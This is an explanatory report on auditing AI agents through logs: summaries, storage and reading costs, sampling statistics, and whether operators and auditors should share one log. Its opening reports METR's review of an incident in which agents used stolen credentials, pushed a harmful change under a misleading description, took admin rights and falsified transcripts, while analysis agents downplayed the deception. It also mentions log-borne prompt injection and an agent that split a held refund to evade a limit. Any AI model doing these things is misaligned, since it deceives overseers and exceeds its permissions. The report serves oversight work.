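The researchers could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

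The selection of records greatly affected METR's report. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for any agent that had dealt with the message board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. METR then substantially revised and expanded its report. On their third visit, the researchers learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, was an agent's name.

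At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens, so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents directed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked selected passages against the originals, but often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

METR describes several errors the analysis agents made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers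 asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first summary may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Another drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader was that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

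The researchers handled missing records more rigorously. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their set of transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and preserved a little over 90% of that activity. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because restarting the agent's working environment had erased it. An unknown number of transcripts ended early.

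Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but its analysis agents overlooked some, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. A more skilful falsification might have left no trace. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, so METR can't exclude tampering, though it considers it unlikely. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

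METR concludes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes, but that people alone couldn't have done the work in six days. Most auditors of agents will probably face the same choice between people's accuracy and agents' speed. The researchers could qualify their findings so precisely because they had the original transcripts. They could not have discovered the errors from the thousand pages of analysis alone.

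### A lead, not proof

The value of a summary to an auditor depends on the verdict. If a summary includes the fact that R-1204 paid €96 in two parts, the auditor can open the run, find the held call and the two payments, and judge whether the retailer's rule about refunds above €50 covers a split refund. The finding is then based on the log entries, regardless of how well the summary was written or whether the model understood the case.

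A summary is far weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. In Zhao's method, the verdict "supported" requires evidence that every action in scope complied. If 360,000 run summaries mention no violation, the auditor can't tell from them whether there was none or the summariser left some out. The company under audit may also have chosen the model and written its instructions. It could tell the model to focus on customer satisfaction and get summaries that are accurate but useless to the auditor.

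Operators can accept weaker evidence because they can often reverse their decisions. If a summary suggests that the agent is splitting refunds, an operator can pause it, read the log entries, and restart it ten minutes later if the summary was wrong. A summary that misses a problem is more dangerous because the operator has no reason to look further.

A stored summary is good evidence of what the operators knew. If Operator A read at 14:30 that R-1204 had ended normally, that helps explain why nobody stopped the agent. The harness should therefore log each summary shown to operators as its own entry, with the time and the reader.

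### Safeguards for summaries

Every sentence in a summary should carry the identifiers of the log entries it relies on, as an alert should. Software can then catch invented details by checking that those entries exist and that the sums, times and names match. Summaries of summaries need to keep the identifiers of the original entries, because a link to another summary is little proof.

Links don't help with omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. Ordinary software, without a model, can add the facts that the retailer already knows to be important to the summary. For R-1204 it could add "held calls: 1; approvals by a person: 0; payments: 2, total €96". An operator would see at once that something was odd. The list should include blocked and retried calls, errors and changes to the rules, because a model might leave these out when a run ended well.

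The log should also record the model and version that wrote each summary, the full prompt, the time, and which entries the model received. The last item is easy to overlook, but in the test by Madvil and colleagues, 23% of the software traces were too long for GPT-5.4 to read in one pass. If a company's software truncates such traces without warning, the summary will cover only the beginning.

Sumers and colleagues keep their exact prompt secret because people could use it to mislead the summariser. A customer's message about a refund could likewise contain instructions meant for whatever model later reads the log. The retailer can keep the prompt confidential and still seal it in the log for the auditor.

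A second reader is useful if it is likely to make different mistakes. METR's experience suggests that another copy of the same model may share the first one's biases. The retailer could use a model from a different company, give it the original entries without the first summary, and ask it to find reasons the run may have broken the rules. A person would then review any disagreements. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because in the *Hearsay* experiments, models from three companies all overrated how well the log supported their answers.

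People still need to read some runs in full. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, considers it important to inspect at least a few transcripts by hand before using models to analyse the rest, and suggests choosing them by features such as length or whether the agent succeeded. To check summaries, people should read both the runs a summary cites and runs chosen at random, as Anthropic's reviewers do. They should also read some runs with reassuring summaries, which reviewers following Anthropic's procedure mostly don't open.

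Checking summaries against full runs is slow. If each refund run took as long to examine as a TRAIL trace, an auditor could check about 400 in 30 eight-hour days. If those 400 were chosen at random and none of their summaries had a serious omission, up to about 2,700 summaries from the whole period could still have one, at 95% confidence. An auditor who needs to know about one specific kind of omission, such as a hidden hold, would do better to search the full log for it.

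Summaries also need the same protection as the log. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to a summary as to the original text, because it may contain the same private information. The retailer also has to include summaries when it erases data. If it destroys the key to a customer's message but keeps a summary that quotes the message, it has not erased the content.

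## What does it cost to write, keep and read the log at production volume?

Reading is by far the most expensive part of using a log. Over the 180-day audit period, the constructed retailer would pay about $64 to index and store all 18 million entries. Having a model read each run once would cost about $54,000, and paying people to glance at every entry would cost about $2 million. Some of the prices behind these figures are assumed, but the gaps are so wide that even large errors wouldn't change the ranking.

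### Writing

Nian and colleagues argue that auditable agents are practical partly because a check before each tool call adds a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) report that figure in *AEGIS*, after sending 1,000 consecutive tool calls through the gate of the same name on a local deployment. The check added more than 14.7 milliseconds to one call in 20, and more than 23.1 milliseconds to one in 100.

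The 8.3 milliseconds cover extracting the call's arguments, sending them to the gate and back, classifying the risk and checking the company's policies. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing the entry or adding it to the hash chain among the steps they timed. The figure therefore mainly reflects the time taken to check a call rather than to log it.

Either way, the delay is small next to a model call, which takes between one and 30 seconds. It would add about 0.4 seconds to a refund run with 50 actions. Other settings, such as the gate's limit of 100 requests a minute from each agent, could matter more. The retailer's 100,000 daily actions would exceed that limit, averaging 104 a minute, if they were all tool calls made by one agent within 16 hours.

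Several other papers time the logging itself. A hash-chained entry takes 0.73 microseconds in *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds its checks into the core of an operating system. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 102 microseconds for a signature and under 15 for extending the chain. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) compares writing to memory with writing to a database, and *Proof of Execution* (2026) measures a longer process that includes the decision to allow an action.

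| System | What the developers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | One hash-chained entry | 0.73 µs |
| Nakrani's library | One hash-chained entry, on one processor core | 22 µs |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | One entry, mostly with synthetic data | 48 µs |
| *Persona-Execution Separation*, in memory | One hash-chained entry | 39–56 µs |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | One signature and one chain update | Up to about 117 µs |
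| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks for a request with one tool call | 174 µs |
| *Proof of Execution* | Permission, sealing and formatting for one execution | 2.7 ms |
| *Persona-Execution Separation*, with a database | One entry in a real product | 6.3–8.9 ms |

The two rows for *Persona-Execution Separation* are the most informative pair. Moving the log from memory to a database made each write more than a hundred times slower, although the database figures come from only 31 writes. Most of the microsecond figures therefore show that hashing is fast, but are little help in estimating how long it takes to store an entry safely.

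A harness can avoid the wait by continuing while other software stores the entry, as *Authenticated Workflows* does. If the machine crashes first, the entry may be lost even though the action took place. *Proof of Execution* instead makes the component that changes anything outside the agent wait until the recorder confirms that it has sealed the entry. The retailer could log searches in the background but wait for confirmation before each payment, because a delay of a few milliseconds matters less than losing the record of an €84 refund.

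These tests are less informative about heavy use. *Persona-Execution Separation* ran 50 calls at once without a slowdown, but the calls didn't compete for one shared log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* didn't measure heavy load. A chain has to take its entries in order, so at 8.9 milliseconds per write, its limit is roughly 112 entries a second. The retailer averages 1.2, well below that, but a company with a hundred times as many runs would average 116 and would need faster storage, or several chains whose latest fingerprints go into a common checkpoint.

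### Keeping

The retailer's log grows by 600 MB a day and reaches 108 GB after 180 days. Suppose, in round numbers, that indexing, which makes entries quickly searchable, costs $0.50 per GB once, and that searchable storage costs $0.03 per GB a month. Indexing everything would then cost $54. The log averages 54 GB over the six months, so storage would add just under $10.

Payloads make up most of this volume. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, an entry without its payload takes up 512 bytes, so the retailer's 18 million entries would need only 9.2 GB without payloads. *Proof of Execution* reports that its trace of eight events takes up 3.1 KB, or 1.1 KB compressed, but that the captured inputs of an agent that reads long documents may add ten to a hundred times as much. If the retailer indexed only the entries and kept the payloads in plain storage at an assumed $0.02 per GB a month, the total would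 fall from $64 to about $11.

A saving of $53 hardly justifies an engineer's afternoon. At a thousand times the volume, the same change would save $53,000 every six months.

Photographs would increase the volume more than any of this, because an average of 6 KB per entry leaves almost no room for them. One 2 MB photograph per run would add 4 GB a day, or 720 GB over the audit period. Plain storage for that would still cost only about $43, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete a photograph that an auditor may need.

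Engineers call fast, searchable storage "hot" and slower, cheaper storage "cold". AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends different retention periods for different kinds of log:

| Kind of log | Retention | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 7–14 days | Development |
| Operational | 30–90 days | Investigating incidents and recent trends |
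| Compliance | 1–7 years | Audits and legal requests |

This works only if the company can tell in advance which entries an auditor will need. If the retailer treated the agent's searches of the refund policy as debugging material and deleted them after 14 days, its auditor would have records of the payments but not of the reasons for them. The operational period is also shorter than both the retailer's audit period and the six months that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

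The retailer could instead keep every entry until the longest applicable period ends, moving it to cold storage after 30 days. The last 30 days of entries, about 18 GB, would stay in hot storage for the operators. An auditor who wanted to search the whole period could have all 108 GB indexed again for $54.

AWS also recommends keeping compliance logs in storage that nobody can alter, and removing personal data before writing to the log. Removing personal data needs care, because the auditor may have to match a payee's name or an order number. Encrypting such fields keeps them available and still lets the company erase them later.

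### Reading everything

At ten seconds per entry, reviewing one day's 100,000 entries would take 278 hours, or a full shift for 35 people. Over 180 days, that is 50,000 hours, which would cost $2 million at an assumed $40 an hour. Ten seconds is enough to look at an entry's fields but not its payload. Reading a complete entry of 1,500 tokens takes about four and a half minutes at 250 words a minute, so reading one day's log would take more than 900 people a full shift.

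Model providers charge by the token. *Insights Generator* (2026), a paper on finding patterns across many agent traces, lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 is $1 for input and $5 for output, and Claude Opus 4.6 is $5 and $25. The example below also includes a hypothetical mid-priced model at $2 and $10.

How often the model reads each entry affects the bill more than the choice of model. A monitor that judges every action as it happens needs the history of the run each time. It reads one entry at the first action, two at the second and 50 at the last:

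`1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,500 × 1,275 ≈ 1.9 million tokens per run`

This is 25.5 times as much as reading the finished run once. Many providers cache text that a model has recently processed and charge less for it. The last row assumes that cached text is charged at one tenth of the normal price.

| Constructed example, input cost per day | Tokens | At $1 | At $2 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
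| Each run once | 150 million | $150 | $300 | $750 |
| Each action with its full history, no cache | 3.8 billion | $3,825 | $7,650 | $19,125 |
| Each action with its full history, cached | 150 million new, 3.7 billion cached | $518 | $1,035 | $2,588 |

An agent that sends its whole history to the model at every step costs about as much to run as a monitor that checks every action with an equally expensive model. Adding such a monitor may therefore roughly double what the company pays for models. Only someone who wants to intervene during the run needs a check after every action. An auditor can have the model read the finished run once and give a verdict on each action, which costs $0.15 per refund instead of $3.83.

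Output tokens can add substantially to the cost. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), one model reviewed equations that another had proposed for the behaviour of materials. With Claude Opus 4.7, the reviewer used about 17,000 input and 6,500 output tokens per run, which cost $0.25. Prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens would give the same total, and output would account for about two-thirds of it. If the retailer's monitor wrote 200 tokens about every action, it would produce 20 million tokens a day, at a cost of $200 at the middle price. A 300-token summary of each run would cost only $6 a day.

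These prices go out of date quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026), a project that compares agents on standard tests, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens, three times the price of Opus 4.6. It also notes that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

Companies may reach a provider's limits before they run out of budget. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran its tests, Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month, even for its highest customer tier. Reading each refund run once, at $300 a day, would cost $9,000 a month. Some of the agents tested also failed silently when a provider limited their requests. A monitor with the same fault would leave runs unread without anyone noticing, so the harness should count the runs that the monitor has processed.

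### Cutting the reading bill

Caching is the safest way to cut costs because the model still receives the same text. It works only if each request begins with exactly the same words as the one before, and only while the provider keeps the cache. If a run waits for an operator's approval, the cache may expire, and the provider then charges full price for the monitor to read the history again.

Screening runs with ordinary code first saves more money but can miss problems. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that plans the permitted calls once per task, using only the user's objective and the list of tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. If code flagged 5% of the retailer's runs, reading them with even the most expensive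 model in the table would cost $37.50 a day. But the model wouldn't check any run that the code failed to flag. In run R-1204, the agent split a held refund of €96 into two payments of €48. Each payment was within the limit, so a simple check of the amounts would have passed both.

A company can also give the model less of each entry. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), developers kept only the time and message text of each entry in industrial test logs, which cut the text the model had to process by about 80%. The same reduction in agent logs would lower the retailer's cost from $300 to $60, but it could remove the field that shows whether a person or a rule approved a refund.

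How much money is saved by reading only the actions that change something outside the agent, such as payments, depends on how much history the model gets. If the last two actions of every run were payment attempts, judging both with their full history and no cache would take 297 million tokens a day, or $594 at the middle price. That is far less than $7,650, but about twice the cost of reading every run once. Judging the same two actions without any history would cost $12, but the model's input would include the payment and not the approval before it. Reading only these actions also misses refunds that were wrongly refused.

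These shortcuts affect only what the model reads. If the company later finds that one missed something, it can go back to the full log and pay for a more thorough reading.

### Published bills

Few figures have been published so far on what it costs to read agents' logs with models. *Insights Generator* compared five systems that analyse a collection of traces and report recurring problems. The average cost per analysis ranged from $5.13 for a single coding agent to $44.21 for the paper's own system, and an analysis took between 15 and 48 minutes. Longer traces raised the cost of the paper's own system from about $17 per analysis on one collection to about $71 on another. Each system's overall average rests on only six analyses, and the averages for the two collections on three each, so these figures indicate the likely range but can't simply be scaled up to 2,000 runs a day.

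*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a total cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, which does not include the cost of reading the logs. The published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. Reading all of them once would cost about $3,100, or 8% of the cost of producing them, at the $1.25 per million tokens that the project lists for GPT-5's input.

The project's researchers used GPT-5 to read 2,184 transcripts through Docent, Transluce's tool for questioning logs. If the transcripts were of average length, reading them all once would have cost roughly $300 for input. Reading them separately for each of the six kinds of behaviour the researchers asked about would have cost about $1,900. These estimates exclude the cost of output.

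The reading was worth its cost at least once, when it revealed that an agent for a customer-service test had received examples from the test, which invalidated results that had cost $1,000 to produce. It also uncovered an agent that refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. The researchers checked samples of flagged runs by hand, but they didn't measure how many problems the model had missed, because finding those in long transcripts takes much more work.

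### Dropping entries when writing

Observability tools often save money by keeping only some of the data. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run, usually at random, whether to keep the run's entries. In tail sampling, it waits until the run has ended and keeps the entries if the run looks interesting, for example because it had errors or long delays. It may also keep a small share of the other runs.

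Head sampling and tail sampling both suit operators quite well. If the retailer used head sampling to keep a random 10% of its runs, the resulting 200 runs a day would be plenty to show that the payment service had become slow. This would also cut the storage bill by about 90%, though that would save the retailer only $58 over six months. Tail sampling would keep R-0412, the run with the possible double payment, because one of its calls timed out.

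An auditor loses far more from sampling. Run R-0977, in which a faulty rule approved a €120 refund, contained no error, so a tail sampler that kept every run with an error and 5% of the rest would have a 95% chance of deleting it. The auditor also couldn't conclude that a person had approved every large refund, since most of the evidence would be gone. AWS warns against logging only errors, because nobody can then reconstruct the full sequence of events.

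Sampling also prevents the log from being checked against the payment service's records. If the harness keeps one run in ten, nine out of ten payments have no matching entry. The €140 payment that the harness failed to log would look the same as payments whose entries the sampler had deleted, so operators would also lose a useful warning that logging had failed.

A random 10% of the log would be enough to estimate how common a fault is, if the auditor could trust the selection. But the auditor couldn't look up a particular customer's refund, or search the other 90% after finding a fault. It is better to write and seal every entry in cheap storage and send only a sample to the operators' observability tool. This keeps the log complete and reduces the amount of data the tool, which is expensive, has to handle.

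### Sampling entries when reading

An auditor can read a random sample and leave the rest of the log intact. To find out how large the sample has to be, suppose that a share p of all entries is faulty. The chance that one randomly drawn entry is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. If a fault rate of p would produce a clean sample no more than 5% of the time, a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

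`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

| Fault rate to rule out | Entries to read, with no fault found | Time at ten seconds each | Faulty entries that the log could still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes | Up to 180,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours | Up to 18,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 83 hours | Up to 1,800 |

The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample, so it would be the same for one day of the retailer's entries as for 180 days. If the auditor finds even one fault, the result no longer holds. With one fault among 2,995 entries, the fault rate could be as high as about 0.16%.

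The last column shows why the choice of unit matters. Up to 18,000 faulty entries would be only 0.1% of a log of 18 million, but if each concerned a different refund, 5% of the retailer's 360,000 refunds could be wrong. An auditor interested in refunds should therefore sample refunds. Reading 2,995 complete runs at ten seconds per entry would take 416 hours, more than the 240 hours in the auditor's 30 working days. Reading 299 runs would take 42 hours and rule out a fault rate of 1%, or 3,600 faulty refunds.

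The formula also holds only if the reader recognises every fault. A reader who misses half of them at random needs 5,990 entries instead of 2,995 to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model that always misses one kind of fault will not find it in a sample of any size.

The other assumption is independence, which means that finding a fault in one sampled entry doesn't change the chance of finding one in the next. This holds if the auditor draws each entry separately from the whole log, but not if the auditor saves time by drawing 60 runs and reading all 50 entries in each. If faults tend to occur together in the same runs, those 3,000 entries may provide little more information than 60 independent observations. Finding no faults would then rule out only fault rates above about 5% of runs.

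Even a properly random sample is poor at finding rare faults that occur close together. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly approves 200 refunds on day 90 and never again. If each leaves one faulty entry in a log of 18 million, the fault rate is about 0.001%. A random sample of 29,956 entries would miss all 200 about 72% of the time. The auditor would then correctly report a fault rate below 0.01%, even though one in ten refunds on day 90 was wrong.

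Sampling only payment entries would help considerably. With one payment per run, a sample of 2,995 would have an 81% chance of including at least one of the 200. If the log showed that the refund rule had changed on day 90, a sample of 29 payments from that day would have a 95% chance.

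## Should auditors and operators share one log?

Auditors and operators can share one log if each group has its own view and access rights and the company compares the log with a record from outside the harness. This conclusion rests mostly on reasoning and experience in other fields, because there is very little direct evidence.

### One disputed refund under four designs

In the constructed run R-0412, Operator A approved one refund of €84. The first payment attempt timed out, and the harness tried again. Suppose both attempts went through. Five months later, the retailer's accountants notice the extra €84 and ask customer C-118 to return it. The customer believes it was compensation for the trouble. An auditor has to establish whether anyone approved a second payment and what the operators knew.

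| Design | Operator at 10:07 | Auditor five months later |
|---|---|---|
| One log with one display | The timeout is one of the day's 100,000 entries on the screen, and Operator A probably misses it | Finds the approval and both attempts, and knows that Operator A could see the same entries |
| One log with a view for each reader | Operator A reads "€84 refund paid on second attempt, check for double payment", opens the run, sees only payment P-7730 and closes the alert | Follows the alert's identifier to the approval, both attempts and the operator's decision, but needs a bank statement to confirm that the first attempt paid |
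| Separate operational and audit logs | Operator A gets the same alert from the operational log and closes it | Finds one approval and one payment in the audit log; the retailer deleted the operational log, with the timeout and the alert, after 90 days |
| One log checked against a second writer | Operator A reads "Customer C-118 received €84 twice", with both payment numbers, and can try to recover the money that day | Gets the payment records directly from the payment service and compares them with the single approval |

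A single display cannot suit both the operator and the auditor. If the retailer shortened it to a list of alerts, Operator A would notice the timeout, but the auditor would not see the details of the approval.

The retailer could keep separate logs and copy retries, alerts and operators' decisions into the audit log. But the next dispute might depend on something else, such as a search that returned last year's policy. After enough of these additions, the audit log would be a second copy of the full log.

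Only the last design is likely to prevent the dispute. But its advantage comes from the payment service's record, which a retailer with separate logs could also use. The choice between shared and separate logs therefore has to depend on other factors.

### The case for sharing

With two logs, two pieces of software describe the same event, and eventually their descriptions will differ. One might log the retry in R-0412 as a second attempt and the other as a new payment. The auditor would have to work out which is right, and the retailer could present whichever version suited it. The auditor would also learn less from such a conflict than from a mismatch with the payment service's records, because the harness wrote both logs.

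A shared log also lets people follow one identifier from an alert to the evidence. Without a common identifier, each tool has to work out which entries belong together. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes this problem in the website software Drupal. Drupal's AI tools put the links between calls into text labels with undocumented prefixes, which each dashboard had to decode. One update introduced a prefix that no existing dashboard could read. Operators and auditors using different dashboards could then see different sets of calls for the same run.

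The strongest argument for sharing one log is that people who use a log every day notice when it breaks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of records disappeared without warning when two processes wrote to one log at the same time, and 31.32% did when eight processes wrote to it. If the retailer's harness lost entries at the lower rate, about 9,700 would go missing every day. Operators would soon notice runs without a result, but if nobody opened a separate audit log for 180 days, about 1.7 million entries would be missing before anyone knew.

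However, daily use protects only the fields that operators look at. A software update could stop the harness from logging the version of the refund rule, and nothing would change on the operators' screens. The retailer would need an automatic daily check of the fields that only auditors use.

### The case for separation

Separate logs make it easier to give people different access. Operators need customers' messages to resolve cases, while auditors may need only a few of them. Separation of duties, a control in the NIST catalogue of security controls (AC-5), divides sensitive tasks among people so that no one can misuse the system alone. Under that principle, the refund team shouldn't administer the log that auditors use to check its work.

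Separate logs can also have their own retention and sampling rules, so cutting operational data to save money can't remove audit evidence. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes a shared stream where that could happen. The platform sends tagged audit records through the same channel as operational messages. It logs decisions to refuse a tool call as warnings but decisions to permit one at "debug" level, which companies often switch off to reduce volume. Audit records have no separate threshold, so a company that switched off debug messages would apparently lose its record of the decisions to permit calls. Another audit record would still show that the tool ran, but not which permissions allowed it.

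However, an audit log can lack details that auditors need. Solace omits tool arguments and model output from its audit records to protect private data. For R-0412, those records would show that `issue_refund` ran and how long it took, but not the €84 amount that made approval necessary.

A small, separate audit log would also leave engineers free to change operational fields, whose names are still changing quickly. According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release of OpenTelemetry's conventions from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the retailer sealed these fields and upgraded halfway through the audit period, its auditor would have to search for both names.

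*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the most developed argument for treating the two kinds of record differently. It argues that developers write ordinary logs for debugging, at their own discretion, and that tagging some entries "for compliance" doesn't turn them into evidence. In its design, the software that authorises an action produces one record with a fixed set of fields, including the full chain of delegation and the policy clauses applied. Other components, such as those that control network and data access, add signed reports on whether they carried out the decision.

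The paper also requires that an auditor who has only some of the records can still set limits on what the agent may have done. In a test on a thousand synthetic workflows, its method never ruled out an action that had taken place. The paper calls such records "complete by construction", but they are complete only for actions that pass through the authorising software. If an unlogged payment went by another route, a second writer would still be needed to reveal it.

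*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* strictly distinguishes evidence records from operational data but doesn't require separate storage. Companies can send the evidence records to their existing monitoring and analysis tools, and shared identifiers link them to the operational data. The paper therefore supports stricter rules for some entries more than it supports two logs. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. It lists auditability, legibility and human oversight as separate principles for agents, but also recommends using the audit data for monitoring.

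Full separation can make some audits impossible. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese identity system for agents in which two agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and a person. One agency logs which reference it handed over and under what authority, and the other logs which reference it resolved. Neither agency alone can trace an agent to a person, which protects privacy. But no oversight body can currently combine the two logs, so nobody can audit the whole process. The retailer has no comparable reason to give up that ability.

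### A common record with views for different roles

Shi and DiFranzo favour role-specific views, which would keep most of the advantages of both designs. Each reader would get the evidence needed for one task without all the private data in a full trace. Every view carries the same action identifier, so an explanation written later stays linked to the event it describes.

People affected by an action would also have a view of the log, showing only the part that concerns them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. Customer C-118 could then quote R-0412 in a complaint without access to the retailer's systems.

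The proposal comes from Shi and DiFranzo's study of 63 public documents. The documents described traces far more often than checks before an action, and clear descriptions of how to repair or challenge an action were even rarer.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
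| Independence of whoever checks the result | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function didn't apply to one document. Many of the "partly described" cases mention something like human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or which effects can be undone.

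The study indicates that a shared log is likely to start as a developer's log. Developers already describe traces well, and they design them mainly for debugging and for scoring agents on tests. If a company simply gives its auditors access to these traces, the fields that auditors need will be missing. But the counts don't show whether role-specific views work, and Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that they haven't evaluated their proposals.

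### How records change the work they describe

An operator who knows that an auditor will read a note may write it differently. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. The title is their term for the way organisations and employees adapt to record-keeping. Of the respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details.

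Other survey answers were less encouraging. Twenty-three respondents had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping, and 47 said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 31 said theirs kept records to comply with laws or regulations. One respondent described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

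The survey shows that the problem exists and that records collected for one purpose often serve another. Its figures shouldn't be read as rates for companies that run agents, because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and the questions covered algorithmic systems of all kinds.

A sealed log would expose anyone who changed data and then changed it back, because both changes would remain in it. It wouldn't stop Operator A from writing "checked, no problem" after a two-second glance, or from discussing doubts with a colleague by phone to keep them out of the log. Separate logs would reduce the pressure to do either only if auditors never saw the operational log, but then auditors wouldn't see the operators' reasons for their decisions.

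The retailer could instead require a short reason for each decision and leave informal discussion out of the log. It could also forbid managers from using the log in performance reviews. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit how such records are used to monitor workers. The auditor could check whether managers complied if the system also logged who opened the entries about each operator.

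### OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary

Different tools can already share data about agents through OpenTelemetry. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation's start, its end and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. For R-0412, a harness could write one span for the whole run and one for each model call and tool call. An alerting program, a debugging screen and an archive could all read the same spans. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry's conventions now cover creating and calling agents, planning, and executing tools.

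But their default settings suit developers better than auditors. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, a Python library, emits detailed events about model calls only if someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the list of tools available to the model optional, so an auditor may not be able to tell whether the refund agent could also have issued a voucher. TinyFish, another software vendor, argues that the conventions are designed for developers. They identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits.

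The conventions were still in development in May 2026. A company can use them for its operational data and copy the facts that auditors need into a small set of fields whose names it controls. The span's identifier would link those fields to the operational data.

### Event sourcing

Event sourcing is an established way of building software in which the program stores every change as an event and never overwrites one. A bank that works this way would store each deposit and withdrawal, and calculate the balance from them. Developers often add read models, which are separate tables computed from the events for a particular use. The retailer's list of open alerts and its auditor's list of refunds above €50 could be two read models of one log.

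Read models let each reader search quickly without adding a second source of truth. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that two kinds of search through a log of 50,000 lines took 0.16 and 0.68 seconds. If search time grew in proportion to the log's size, the same searches through the retailer's 18 million entries would take about one and four minutes. Operator A has 29 seconds for each run, so Operator A needs a table that already contains the answer.

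If a read model contains an error, engineers can correct the software and recompute the table from the original events. An auditor can also recompute the retailer's list of large refunds to check that it includes every large refund in the log. Recomputing works best for views based on fixed rules, because a language model may not produce the same text twice.

Event sourcing has drawbacks. A read model can lag behind the log by seconds or longer, so an operator may act on outdated information. Software must still be able to read old events after their format changes. Event sourcing alone also does not protect against an owner who rewrites the events, so the log still needs a seal and an outside witness.

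*A²E* (2026) describes a system for testing agents that uses a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. One central server stores the traces, and the evaluation software reads them and writes its scores back. The display can read this data but can't change evaluation records. The retailer's screens could work the same way, with a separate, logged route for operators' decisions.

### Crash recorders and quick-access recorders

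Airlines and accident investigators have used the same flight measurements for decades. After an accident, investigators read the flight data recorder, which stores at least the last 25 hours of data in a casing built to survive impact and fire. Many aircraft also have a quick-access recorder, which has little or no crash protection but lets the airline collect the data easily after ordinary flights. Often, a single unit gathers measurements from the aircraft's sensors and sends them to both recorders.

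Airlines use software to search the quick-access data for events such as an unusually fast approach, much as an exception view picks out unusual refunds. This routine use can also reveal a faulty sensor before an investigator needs its data. But it doesn't test the crash recorder, so aviation rules also require periodic checks of that recorder. The retailer should likewise test the sealed copy of its log rather than assume it is sound because the operators' screens work.

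Aviation also separates access by purpose. The US aviation regulator has agreed not to use data from approved monitoring programmes of this kind to punish airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This gives pilots less reason to resist monitoring. A similar promise from the retailer would address some of the concerns in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues.

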